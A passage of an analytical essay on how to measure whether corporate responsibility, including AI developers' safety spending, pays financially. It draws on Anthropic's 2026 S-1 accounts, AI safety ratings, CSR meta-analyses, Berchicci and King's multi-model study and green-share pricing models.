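Return on assets measures recent performance, and safety research lowers it immediately because American accounting rules generally require companies to deduct research spending from profit in the year it occurs. Suppose a company spends $50 million on research that prevents $15 million of losses in each of the following five years. The research saves $75 million in total, but it lowers profit by the full $50 million in the first year. In a study that compares spending with return on assets in the same year, the project would look like a failure.

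The market-to-book ratio divides the market value of a company's shares by the value of the owners' stake in its accounts. It reflects what investors expect to happen later. According to Berchicci and King, Hillman and Keim preferred a market measure because they expected social performance to affect long-term value and assets such as reputation, which accounts largely leave out. However, the ratio also moves with investors' moods.

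A share return is the change in the share price plus any dividends, divided by the starting price. Higher profit does not always bring a higher return, as in the case of the two chemical manufacturers.

Survival means that the company still exists after some number of years. This measure suits studies of small firms, many of which fail. It is of little use for large ones, and a company can disappear without failing, for example when a rival buys it at a high price.

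None of the four measures competitive position directly.

### Anthropic's first half of 2026

The accounts of Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, show how much the choice of measure matters. On 26 October 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*, in Financial Express, reports revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first six months of the year, and total assets of $147.4 billion at the end of June.

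| First half of 2026 | Amount | As a share of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | −$80.7bn | −55% |
| Operating loss | −$0.7bn | −0.5% |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.6bn | +1.1% |
| Cash from operations | +$3.9bn | +2.7% |

Most of the difference between the first and second rows is a charge of $72.4 billion, mainly on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 million and may exchange the loan for a million shares, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $60, the note is worth $60 million. The company records a $50 million loss, although it has paid out no cash. The existing owners do bear a cost, because the lender gets $60 million of shares for $10 million. But that cost arises because the company became more valuable, so it isn't evidence that the business is losing money.

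Such charges continued in the third quarter, although *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) had called the charge one-time. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives a nine-month total of $94.3 billion for these revaluations, so the third quarter added about $22 billion.

The charge accounts for about 90% of the first-half net loss, and the operating loss accounts for less than 1%. Most of the remaining $7.7 billion probably came from the accounting for financing agreements with Anthropic's business partners, the main item CNN Chile names under other expenses for the nine months.

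The cash figure in the last row comes from Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Tully's total for cash and short-term investments is about $10 billion lower than in other accounts of the filing, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, also gives $3.9 billion for cash flow. Tully subtracts $482 million of spending on equipment and other long-lived assets to get free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

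Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is profitable, which is true on the adjusted measure but not on the operating one. Adjusted income excludes the cost of paying staff in shares, among other things, and cash flow excludes it too because no cash changes hands. Muppidi and Hirsch also report that the company earned more than $1 billion of interest on its cash in those six months. American companies normally count interest received as operating cash flow, so about a quarter of the $3.9 billion may be a return on investors' money.

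Net income and operating income can also move in opposite directions, so a researcher's choice between them can affect whether performance appears to improve. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic's net loss shrank from $66.3 billion in the second quarter to $23.3 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million.

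Part of that decline arguably comes from responsible conduct. CNN Chile attributes the third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity and $2 billion of non-cash charges for the company's donation programme. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A study relating donations to operating profit would find a cost here simply because donation charges are subtracted when operating profit is calculated.

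Random error in a financial measure mostly makes an estimate less precise. The revaluation charge does more harm because it is systematic. The faster investors raise their valuation of a developer with convertible notes, the bigger the loss it reports. Ranking AI developers by net income could therefore put the most successful one last.

Market measures became available only on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares opened at $111.50, against $83 in the offering (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Investors who had received shares in the offering were up 34% at the open, but those who bought at the opening price were soon down as the price fell. At $83, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting the shares already issued, or $1.5 trillion if shares it may still have to issue are included (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic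 opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Those valuations are 7.5 and 10 times the company's total assets in June. At the opening price, the multiples are about 10 and 14.

The net loss has almost no bearing on whether the company survives. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fall due within twelve months. The total commitments, about $895 billion, are a more serious threat if revenue stops growing.

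Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, which would be extraordinary in almost any other industry, but Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled then relative to OpenAI and others. If he is right, its sales grew while its competitive position weakened.

### Ratings of AI safety

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. These frameworks are the documents in which developers describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

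These scores measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may not reflect what companies do, and that their scoring assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company has kept its word.

California's SB-53 could further weaken the link between documents and conduct. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. A developer that worries about fines has a reason to promise less, so its score could fall even as its safety spending rises.

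The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes a broader measure, the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades each company on public documents and its answers to a survey. The index covers governance, information sharing and plans for controlling very capable systems, as well as safety frameworks. It also includes some results, such as how models perform on safety benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI both received the highest grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+.

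Five developers appear in both the institute's July 2025 index and SaferAI's ratings from the same month, and the two rankings partly agree. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. SaferAI ranked Meta third, Google DeepMind fourth and xAI fifth, while the institute ranked Google DeepMind third, xAI fourth and Meta fifth. The rank correlation is 0.7, but with only five companies, two random orderings would match at least that well about 12% of the time. The raters also read many of the same documents, so their agreement is weak evidence that either has measured safety correctly.

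Changing the criteria can change even which company ranks first. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures about keeping promises to the US government. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%.

None of these ratings measures how much money, computing power or time a developer gives up for safety, and developers may earn some of their credit for steps that require very little of these. For example, Anthropic's filing describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect a majority of the company's directors. A rater can give credit for the trust as soon as it exists, even if it never makes the company do anything expensive. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will act as a safety body and notes that the founders and employees together can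 overrule it.

### What a measure of costly safety investment needs

A usable measure of costly safety investment would count only the money, computing power, staff time and days of delay that a developer would not have committed anyway. Much of the work that developers label as safety also makes a model follow instructions more reliably, which customers pay for. If a developer spends $300 million on such work and would have spent $200 million of it for commercial reasons alone, its costly safety investment is $100 million.

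Delay may be the largest cost, though it doesn't appear in any budget. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $184 million a day. Suppose a developer of that size delays a new model by 30 days for extra testing, and the model would have raised revenue by 5%. The developer loses about $276 million in sales, before subtracting the computing costs it would have had in serving those customers. That is almost three times the $100 million in the budget, so a researcher who counted only the budget would badly understate what the developer gave up.

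A study also needs to report each amount as a share of the developer's total, because a developer that triples its computing capacity can double its safety computing and still devote a smaller share to it. The study should separate precautions that protect paying customers from those that protect strangers, since in theory the first kind is more likely to pay for itself.

Results should be measured separately from safety spending. Serious incidents per unit of use, or failures in tests that outsiders design and run, would show whether the spending reduced harm. Combining spending and results into one score would repeat the flaw in the KLD scores, because a developer that spent heavily on useless precautions could score the same as one that spent little on effective ones.

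Finally, someone has to record the figures at the time, using definitions that stay the same across companies and years, and keep the original file. The amount a developer would have spent anyway is the hardest figure to recover later. Before each release, a developer could record the date it would have launched without the extra tests and have an outside auditor check the entry. Reconstructing that date a year later would mean relying on people who already knew how the launch had gone.

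## Correlations across firms

Hundreds of studies have compared companies' scores for responsible conduct with their financial results. On average, companies with better scores do slightly better financially. Researchers disagree about how much better, and about whether a company's results improve when its score rises.

### The average correlation

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), in *Corporate Social and Financial Performance*, pooled 52 studies with 33,878 observations and reported a correlation of about 0.36 between social and financial performance. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009), in *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?*, pooled 251 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.13 and a median of 0.09. The newer studies in their collection had smaller correlations.

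Most of the gap between 0.36 and 0.13 comes from a correction. Orlitzky and colleagues observed an average correlation of about 0.18. Random error in measuring conduct and financial performance weakens a correlation, so they estimated how large it would have been without that error. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a measure's variance that isn't noise. If half the variance in both social scores and financial results were noise, both reliabilities would be 0.5, as would the square root of their product, and a correlation of 0.18 would become 0.36. The correction therefore accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.23 gap. The remaining 0.05 reflects other differences, such as which studies each team included.

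This correction makes sense if the errors are random. But if raters give companies better marks for conduct because the companies are profitable, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction doubles the exaggeration. Orlitzky and colleagues found a stronger link when researchers measured responsibility by reputation than when they used other measures. This favoritism would produce that pattern, but so would a real financial benefit from a good reputation. Even if the errors are random, the uncorrected figure is more useful to an investor who can see only the published scores.

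The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one measure explained by a straight-line relation with the other. A correlation of 0.1 therefore explains 1% of the variance in companies' financial performance, and a correlation of 0.36 explains 13%. If both measures follow a bell curve, a company in the top half for responsibility has a 53% chance of being in the top half for financial performance when the correlation is 0.1, and a 62% chance when it is 0.36.

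A correlation that is nearly useless for picking one company can still correspond to a lot of money. In Berchicci and King's sample of 2,024 companies, four versions of the social score had correlations of 0.07 to 0.08 with return on assets. Return on assets averaged 4.2%, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 12 percentage points. A company whose social score was one standard deviation above average therefore tended to have a return on assets about one percentage point higher. For a company with $10 billion of assets, that is about $100 million a year. The correlation doesn't show whether responsibility caused the difference.

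Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh also separated the studies by type of conduct and found that discovered wrongdoing was more strongly linked to financial performance than doing good was. This matters for safety because much safety spending is meant to prevent a bad event, and nobody may notice when it succeeds. But a study of revealed misdeeds leaves out the companies that got away with it. Suppose breaking a safety rule saves a company $10 million and carries a 20% chance of discovery, which would cost $30 million. Each company that gets caught ends up $20 million worse off, so breaking the rule would look expensive in a study of those companies. Across all the companies that break it, however, the average gain is $4 million.

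In *Strategic CSR*, Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues tested four explanations for the positive average link between responsibility and financial performance. Responsible conduct might improve a company's reputation, lead employees and lenders to treat the company better in return, reduce its risks, or help it innovate. They used 344 studies covering 402,863 company-years (one company observed for one year). They predicted that the four explanations would account for the whole link, but together these accounted for only 20% of it.

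If the total correlation were 0.10, the four routes would explain 0.02 of it. The rest could come from other benefits, from poor measurement of these four, or from confounders such as good management. Even the explained part may not be causal, since a well-managed company is likely to have a good reputation and new products as well as a high responsibility score. Vishwanathan and colleagues use the term "strategic CSR" only for responsible conduct that improves financial performance. Strategic CSR therefore pays by definition, and a manager can't use the definition to identify beforehand which precautions qualify.

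*Demystifying the impact of moderators in the corporate sustainability performance and firm performance relationship* (2026), a meta-analysis of 82 studies in the *International Journal of Management Reviews*, again finds a positive link. Responsible conduct was associated with better financial performance later, but the analysis did not confirm that better financial performance was associated with more responsible conduct later. This is some evidence against the idea that the link exists only because profits pay for good conduct, though lasting differences between companies could also produce this pattern.

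### Missing studies and misleading counts

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals publish some results more readily than others, and it can severely distort a meta-analysis. If many studies each covered 100 companies and the true correlation were 0.1, only about 17% of them would find a statistically significant positive correlation, meaning one larger than chance alone would usually produce. If journals published only those studies, the average published correlation would be about 0.25.

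If the true correlation were zero and journals used the same rule, the average published correlation would be about 0.23. A reader of the journals could hardly distinguish a real link from no link. The difference would be in the number of unpublished studies, which would be about 83 of every 100 if there were a real link and between 97 and 98 if there were none.

Real journals are not this selective, and they may not always prefer positive results. Berchicci and King suggest that reviewers may like surprising findings, which could explain why a paper reporting no link appeared soon after Waddock and Graves reported a positive one.

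Researchers often look for publication bias by comparing small studies with large ones. Small studies have more random error, so if journals favor positive results, the small studies they publish tend to show larger correlations. The 2026 meta-analysis found no evidence of publication bias. This reduces the concern about unpublished studies, but a comparison by size may not detect cases where researchers try several analyses of the same large dataset and report the one they like best.

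Vote counting, which tallies how many studies found each kind of result, discards even more information. According to IR Impact's *Largest-ever analysis of ESG investment studies sees ‘well-founded’ relation to profit* (2015), Gunnar Friede, Timo Busch and Alexander Bassen reported that 90% of the studies they reviewed found a "non-negative" relation, and concluded that "Investing in ESG pays financially."

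The 90% figure doesn't support that conclusion. If responsibility had no effect and every study used the usual 5% significance test, about 2.5% of studies would find a significant negative link by chance. Assuming "non-negative" means without a significant negative result, 90% is below the 97.5% expected if there were no effect. Friede, Busch and Bassen also found that the large majority of studies were positive, which is better evidence of a link, though confounding or publication bias could also produce that majority.

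A review by NYU Stern School of Business and Rockefeller Asset Management has a similar problem. According to Institutional Investor's *ESG and Alpha*, it covered 1,000 studies, of which almost 60% found that ESG investments did as well as conventional ones or better. That figure combines studies that found a benefit with studies that found none.

Vote counting can also hide a real effect. If the true correlation is 0.1, about 83% of studies with 100 companies would find no significant correlation, compared with about 11% of studies with 1,000 companies. A vote count therefore depends partly on how many companies each study included.

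Meta-analyses that average the size of the correlation avoid this, but Berchicci and King point out that they combine different measures and methods, and may mix sound studies with badly flawed ones. *The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance*, an influential 2014 study that preceded a boom in sustainable investing, is a possible example of a flawed one. King (2024) reports in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance* that he could not replicate its methods or results. He also argues that its evidence, even as published, is too weak to support its claims about financial performance.

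Institutional Investor reports that Orlitzky has since disavowed meta-analysis of this subject, because researchers' measures and methods differ too much to combine meaningfully. King also co-wrote that article, so it isn't neutral. If Orlitzky is right, it is better to compare studies that used the same data.

### Six papers with the same data

Berchicci and King did this with six *Strategic Management Journal* papers that together have more than ten thousand citations. All six took their social scores from KLD and financial data from Standard & Poor's. Waddock and Graves published the earliest in 1997. McWilliams and Siegel, Hillman and Keim, Hull and Rothenberg, Barnett and Salomon, and Zhao and Murrell published the other five over the next two decades.

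| Paper | Main choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waddock and Graves (1997) | Controlled for size, debt and industry | Positive link |
| McWilliams and Siegel (2000) | Added controls for research and advertising | No link |
| Hillman and Keim (2001) | Separated treatment of stakeholders from stances on social issues | Positive for treatment of stakeholders, negative for social issues |
| Hull and Rothenberg (2008) | Let the link vary with research spending and industry advertising | Positive for companies that do little research |
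| Barnett and Salomon (2012) | Allowed a curve instead of a straight line | Low and high scorers did better than those in between |
| Zhao and Murrell (2016) | Repeated the 1997 analysis with more data | Positive for accounting profit, none for market value |

Some of these results can be true together. If low and high scorers both do better than those in the middle, a straight line fitted to all the companies may be flat, and a researcher who fits only that line will report no link. A positive link for one kind of conduct and a negative link for another can also cancel out in the total score. But McWilliams and Siegel's finding directly challenged Waddock and Graves, because it implied that the original link came from research and development (R&D) spending, a confounder they had left out.

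Berchicci and King expected the link to shrink when they held R&D constant in their larger sample, but found a strong effect in the opposite direction. The correlations they report partly explain this. R&D spending as a share of sales had a correlation of only 0.058 with Waddock and Graves's version of the social score. Its correlation was +0.177 with the market-to-book ratio and −0.323 with return on assets, the latter probably in part because accountants deduct research spending from profit immediately.

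Let *r* be the correlation between the social score and financial performance, *a* the correlation between the social score and R&D, and *b* the correlation between R&D and financial performance. In a linear model that controls only for R&D, an increase of one standard deviation in the social score is associated with a change of (*r* − *ab*)/(1 − *a*²) standard deviations in financial performance.

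| | Link before holding R&D constant | Link after |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 0.083 | 0.102 |
| Market-to-book ratio | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Controlling for R&D can raise or lower the link between responsibility and financial performance, depending on how a researcher measures financial performance, but here the link remains with both measures. This doesn't prove McWilliams and Siegel wrong about their own data, which covered fewer companies and years and rated responsibility as yes or no instead of on a full range of scores. Berchicci and King concluded that the effect of R&D remains unknown.

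### 3,200 analyses of one sample

Whether to control for R&D is one of many choices a researcher makes. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this a "garden of forking paths", because each choice leads to a different analysis and readers usually see only the final one. Berchicci and King listed the choices in the six papers and ran the analysis with almost every combination of them.

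They used two measures of financial performance, four ways of building the social score and three shapes for the link (a straight line, a curve, and a line whose slope depends on R&D). They compared companies in two ways and used many sets of controls, such as size, debt, advertising, year and the previous year's financial performance. After removing duplicates, they ran each of the remaining 3,200 models on the same 15,066 company-years from 1991 to 2015.

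| Share of models with each result | Significant positive link | No significant link | Significant negative link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-to-book ratio | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Return on assets | 50% | 47% | 3% |

About half of these models show a positive link and a small share show a negative one, so a researcher who chose a model after seeing the results could report whichever answer they wanted.

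The percentages depend on how many versions of each model are on the list, so they are not probabilities that responsibility pays. If Berchicci and King had added versions with another control for only the models that tend to give positive results, the share of positive results would have risen without any new evidence about companies.

The weighting of the parts of the social score made little difference here. The four versions of the score had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with one another, and all four gave a significant positive link in simple linear regressions across companies. The result changed depending on whether the model compared companies with each other or with themselves over time.

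### Between companies and within them

A between-firm comparison tests whether companies with higher scores make more profit than those with lower scores, while a within-firm comparison tests whether a company makes more profit in years when its own score is higher. The two results can have opposite signs, as an example with three invented companies shows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
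| Firm A | Score 15, return 4.5% | Score 25, return 3.5% | Score 20, return 4% |
| Firm B | Score 45, return 7.5% | Score 35, return 8.5% | Score 40, return 8% |
| Firm C | Score 55, return 12.5% | Score 65, return 11.5% | Score 60, return 12% |

When the firms' averages are compared, a score 10 points higher goes with a return on assets 2 percentage points higher, but within each firm, the same increase in score goes with a return 1 percentage point lower. Firms A and C raised their scores and their returns fell, while Firm B lowered its score and its return rose, so a bad year for the whole economy can't explain the pattern within firms.

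If a researcher fits one line to all six observations, each extra 10 points appears to raise the return by about 1.7 points. The firms differ from each other much more than any one of them changes over time, so the result mostly reflects differences between firms.

Researchers isolate the within-firm part by giving each company its own baseline, called a firm fixed effect. In the simplest case, they subtract a company's average from each of its observations. Firm C's scores become −5 and +5, and its returns become +0.5 and −0.5. This removes Firm C's high average return from the calculation, along with everything else about the firm that stays the same in both years.

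The positive link disappeared when Berchicci and King added firm fixed effects. Their straight-line and curved models, of which there appear to be 1,024, produced only 8 positive estimates, none of them significant. Almost all the other estimates were negative, but only 60, or about 6%, were significant.

The percentages in the table of 3,200 models imply about 1,550 significant positive results. Since none came from these 1,024 models, at least two-thirds of the 1,920 models without fixed effects must have given a significant positive link. The table shows an even chance of a positive result because it combines models without fixed effects, which mostly give one, with models that include fixed effects, which almost never do.

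The negative results are harder to account for. The table implies about 240 of them, and Berchicci and King don't explain where 180 of those came from.

### Is the within-firm link negative?

Berchicci and King write in their abstract that year-to-year differences within companies imply a negative association. Nearly all of the more than one thousand estimates point in the same direction, but this is weaker support than it may appear because the estimates are not independent. They come from the same companies in the same years, and from four nearly identical scores.

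Suppose there is no within-firm link, but a few companies whose scores rose happened to lose money the following year for unrelated reasons. All 1,024 models include those companies, so nearly all the models may show a negative link. Running them all tests whether the result depends on the researcher's choices, but they are not 1,024 independent tests of whether the sample was unlucky.

The 6% figure has the same weakness. If there were no link and the models were independent, about 2.5% would be significantly negative by chance. But these models are so similar that chance variation in one sample could easily make the share much larger than 2.5%, or zero, so 6% may not be even weak evidence of a real cost.

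The sizes of the estimates are more informative. For each version of the social score, Berchicci and King identified the fixed-effects model that fitted the data best. In those models, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a return on assets 0.21 to 0.27 percentage points lower the next year. Two of the four estimates were just significant at the usual 5% level, and the other two narrowly missed it. For the market-to-book ratio, which averaged about 2.5, the estimates for a company with no R&D spending were effectively zero, ranging from −0.006 to +0.016.

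So there is some evidence of a small short-term cost in accounting profit, and no evidence of a cost in market value. Later in the paper, Berchicci and King write more cautiously that yearly changes have a "negative or negligible" impact, which fits their results better than the abstract does.

Their data are evidence against a large immediate gain from a higher score. Even at the favorable end of the 95% confidence intervals for these four best-fitting models, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a return on assets only about 0.04 points higher. But these estimates are for the published score, and if most of its yearly changes are noise, the effect of real changes in conduct could be several times larger, whether positive or negative.

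### The case for each comparison

The main reason to compare a company with itself over time is to remove the effect of lasting differences between companies. Being in a profitable industry, or having better managers throughout the period, then doesn't affect the result. This solves the problem of the two chemical manufacturers, as long as management doesn't change. If a new chief executive improves both safety and profit, a fixed effect doesn't remove that confounding, and it doesn't remove reverse causation either.

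A within-firm comparison may also miss benefits that are slow to arrive. A company that starts treating its suppliers better pays the cost at once, but the suppliers may need years to trust it. These models relate a score to financial performance one year later, and Berchicci and King acknowledge that the benefits might take longer.

Another problem with the best-fitting models is that they include both a firm fixed effect and the previous year's financial performance. Stephen Nickell showed in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects* (1981) that this combination biases estimates when each company appears for only a few years, and the companies in this sample average about seven years.

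Comparing companies with each other makes more sense if most of them settled into stable habits long ago. Suppose Firm C has treated its workers well for thirty years and earns 12% largely for that reason. Its yearly changes contain almost no information about the benefit of those thirty years, and the fixed effect removes that benefit along with the confounders. Raising its score by another 10 points could still cost it money. A positive between-firm link and a negative within-firm link would then both reflect real effects.

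But Firm C might equally earn 12% because it has good managers, and the between-firm comparison can't distinguish the two explanations. Berchicci and King also mention that companies that acted early may have developed skills that later ones lack, or that high scores may be common in sectors that happen to be profitable. They suggest, too, that money flowing into socially screened funds may have raised the share prices of highly rated companies. That would produce a positive link between ratings and market value even if responsible conduct did nothing for profit.

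A manager deciding whether to raise next year's safety budget needs evidence closer to the within-firm link, but covering a longer period and with a better measure of what changed. Berchicci and King state that their study cannot provide evidence about cause.

### The dispute over material issues

Researchers may find weak links because the scores include too much. A software company's water use probably matters less to its finances than its data security, but a total score may count both equally. In *Corporate Sustainability*, Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2016) tried to separate material issues, which are likely to matter to a company's investors, from immaterial ones.

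Khan, Serafeim and Yoon sorted KLD's items by whether they were material to a company's industry, using guidelines from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), a non-profit founded in 2011. SASB treats employee health and safety as material for coal companies, for example, but not for software companies. The shares of companies whose scores on material issues were improving had positive alpha, meaning that they returned more than a standard model predicts from features such as company size.

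Institutional Investor puts the extra return for the top fifth of companies at 3 to 6 percentage points. Firms including the fund manager Calvert and the index provider Bloomberg took an interest in the approach, and the professionals King and his co-author interviewed cited this study more often than any other.

In a paper published after their study of the 3,200 models, Berchicci and King argued that the result came from how Khan, Serafeim and Yoon had processed the scores. According to Institutional Investor, about 75% of companies had no change in their material score in a given year, which made it hard to form a group of improving companies. Khan, Serafeim and Yoon rescaled the scores with a regression, and companies in the dirtiest industries then tended to rank as more sustainable.

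An invented case shows how rescaling could do this. Suppose a regression predicts that a typical software company's score will rise by 0.3 points in a year and a typical coal company's will fall by 0.2. Neither score changes. The software company is now 0.3 below its prediction and the coal company is 0.2 above, so a researcher who ranks companies by the gap between actual and predicted scores will treat the coal company as the one that improved.

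Figures from *Material ESG Alpha* (2023), an independent study, show why the lack of change is a problem. In its main sample of the 500 largest American companies, the material score rose in 14.4% of company-years, fell in 12.1% and stayed the same in the rest. At those rates, too few companies would improve to fill a top fifth, so more than a quarter of the places would have to go to companies whose scores had not improved.

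Berchicci and King corrected what they saw as the error and also tried nearly 450 alternative models, which varied the sorting of issues, the sample and the statistical method. King says the link vanished after the correction and calls the original estimate a "statistical artifact". The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* is milder, describing the link as weaker and more complicated than the original study suggested.

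*Material ESG Alpha* partly defends the original study. It criticizes Berchicci and King's analysis for relying heavily on a subjective choice of models. It also reproduces the extra return, at 0.22 percentage points a month or about 2.7% a year, which suggests that the rescaling is not the whole explanation. But the extra return becomes indistinguishable from zero once the paper accounts for the tendency of profitable, slow-growing companies to earn higher returns.

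The reason is that large, profitable, slow-growing companies were more likely to improve their material scores in the following year. To check this, the study built a portfolio of such companies without using their ESG scores. Its returns and overall ESG scores were indistinguishable from those of the companies with improving scores, so an investor could apparently have got the same result using financial data alone.

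The study claims that improving scores did not give investors useful information beyond what the accounts already contained. Controlling for profitability removes part of the benefit of better conduct if that conduct makes companies more profitable. This would be a serious problem if the study claimed that conduct has no effect on profit, but it explicitly allows for such an effect. The companies were profitable before their scores improved, which also fits the idea that profit pays for responsible conduct.

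Serafeim later wrote, with Michael Porter and Mark Kramer, that there had never been conclusive evidence that "socially responsible screens deliver alpha". Institutional Investor quotes this as a concession, but it is consistent with his original argument that scores need to focus on material issues. The closest thing to a reply may be Serafeim and Yoon's later finding that share prices rise on good news about material issues. This is evidence that investors care about such news, but it doesn't answer the objection about rescaling. If prices rise as soon as the news arrives, it is also harder to see how investors could earn extra returns by buying the shares months later.

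## Share returns and event studies

As with the two chemical manufacturers, a company's higher profit doesn't bring its shareholders a higher return if the price they paid already reflected it. A share does unusually well only if events turn out better than investors expected. Researchers therefore distinguish the expected return, which investors could forecast when they bought, from the realised return, which they actually received. The difference between the two comes from surprises, which over a few years can easily outweigh the expected return.

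### What investors give up for shares they like

*Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2019) models a market in which investors like owning shares in green companies and dislike owning shares in brown ones, for reasons other than money. Green companies benefit people outside the company, for instance by cleaning up pollution, and brown companies harm them. Every share must have an owner, so the price of green shares rises until their lower return offsets the average investor's liking for them, and the price of brown shares falls until their higher return makes up for the distaste.

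The central equation gives a share's expected return, over and above what a riskless loan would pay:

expected return = *βM* − (*d*/*a*)*g*

*M* is the expected return on the whole market, and *β* is how strongly the share moves with the market. The standard capital asset pricing model predicts a return equal to their product. The rest of the equation is the effect of taste. *g* is the company's greenness (negative for brown companies), *d* is investors' average taste for green shares, weighted by their wealth, and *a* is their aversion to risk.

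Pástor and colleagues set *M* to 8% and *a* to 2. Suppose *d* is 0.04 and two shares each have a *β* of 1. The green share (*g* = 1) has an expected return of 8 − 2 = 6%, and the brown share (*g* = −1) has an expected return of 8 + 2 = 10%.

The buyer of the green share earns two percentage points a year less than the buyer of a neutral share, but the company gets more money for each new share it sells. A low share return can therefore be a sign that responsible conduct has improved the company's access to capital, rather than evidence that it has cost the company money.

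*Green Shields* (2025) expresses a similar idea as a price. In that model, only some investors have the taste, and its demand equations imply that the price rises with both their number and the strength of their taste. If 30% of investors would pay $5 more for a share next year because of its ESG qualities, the share is worth $1.50 more to the market, before discounting to today. (The paper's final pricing formula divides the taste and risk terms by investors' risk aversion, which doesn't follow from its demand equations unless risk aversion equals 1.)

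### Why green shares can win for years

Suppose a green company and a brown company will each pay their shareholders $121 a share in two years and nothing before then. Investors want 10% a year from the brown share but accept 8% from the green one. The brown share therefore costs 121/1.10² = $100 today, and the green share costs 121/1.08² = $103.74. During the first year, green shares become more popular, and investors come to accept 5% a year from them. At the end of that year, the green share therefore costs 121/1.05 = $115.24.

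| | Price today | Price after a year | Return in year 1 | Return in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown share | $100.00 | $110.00 | 10% | 10% |
| Green share, taste unchanged | $103.74 | $112.04 | 8% | 8% |
| Green share, taste grows | $103.74 | $115.24 | 11.1% | 5% |

A study of the first year would find that green shares did better. Yet both companies pay out the same amount, and holding the green share for both years earns 16.6% in total, compared with 21% for the brown share.

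Green shares can also do unexpectedly well because customers switch to green products or governments subsidise those products. In that case the companies' profits rise, and later returns needn't fall. Pástor and colleagues suggest measuring changes in investors' tastes with investor surveys and fund flows, and changes in customers' tastes with consumer surveys and company revenue.

The model is hard to refute with a few years of returns, because it is consistent with green shares doing either worse or better in that time. It does clearly predict that they will do worse over a period long enough for the surprises to average out. Pástor and colleagues acknowledge that separating expected returns from shifts in taste is a major challenge.

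*Dissecting Green Returns* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2021) describes an unusually clean case from German government bonds. Since 2020, Germany has issued green bonds, each with a conventional twin that has the same maturity and payments. In September 2020, the ten-year green bond yielded 0.016 percentage points a year less than its twin, so anyone who held both to maturity was certain to earn less on the green one. By November 2021, the gap had widened to 0.062 points. Yields rose over those fourteen months, and the green bond lost 1.53% of its value while its twin lost 1.90%. The wider gap accounts for the difference, because an extra 0.046 points a year over the nearly nine years left comes to about 0.4 points.

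The same authors found a much larger gap in American shares, which they sorted by environmental scores from the rating firm MSCI. From November 2012 to December 2020, the greenest third beat the brownest third by an average of 0.65 percentage points a month, and its cumulative return was 174 percentage points higher by the end. But share prices and earnings forecasts implied that investors expected lower returns from green shares throughout. The implied annual return was 7.6% for green shares and 8.8% for brown shares at the start, and 4.9% and 6.8% at the end.

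To explain the surprise, Pástor and colleagues used an index of how much American newspapers wrote about climate change and how anxiously they did so. This measure of concern doubled between 2013 and 2017. They estimated that green shares would have had no advantage without the changes in concern and the surprises in earnings.

That supports the model, with some reservations. The newspaper index ended in June 2018, so it can't explain the last two and a half years. Green shares also responded mainly to the previous month's climate news, which is odd if investors act on news promptly. And most of the advantage came from differences between industries, so it may not help a company that becomes cleaner than its direct competitors, such as an oil producer with better pollution controls.

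### The dispute over carbon

Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk appeared to find the opposite. According to Pástor and colleagues, they reported that companies with higher carbon emissions had higher risk-adjusted returns from 2005 to 2017. The higher returns could be a premium for the risk that governments will tax or restrict emissions. But the relationship appeared only for total emissions, not for emissions per unit of sales. Görgen and co-authors combined several carbon measures for 2010 to 2017 and found a slightly negative premium that was not statistically significant.

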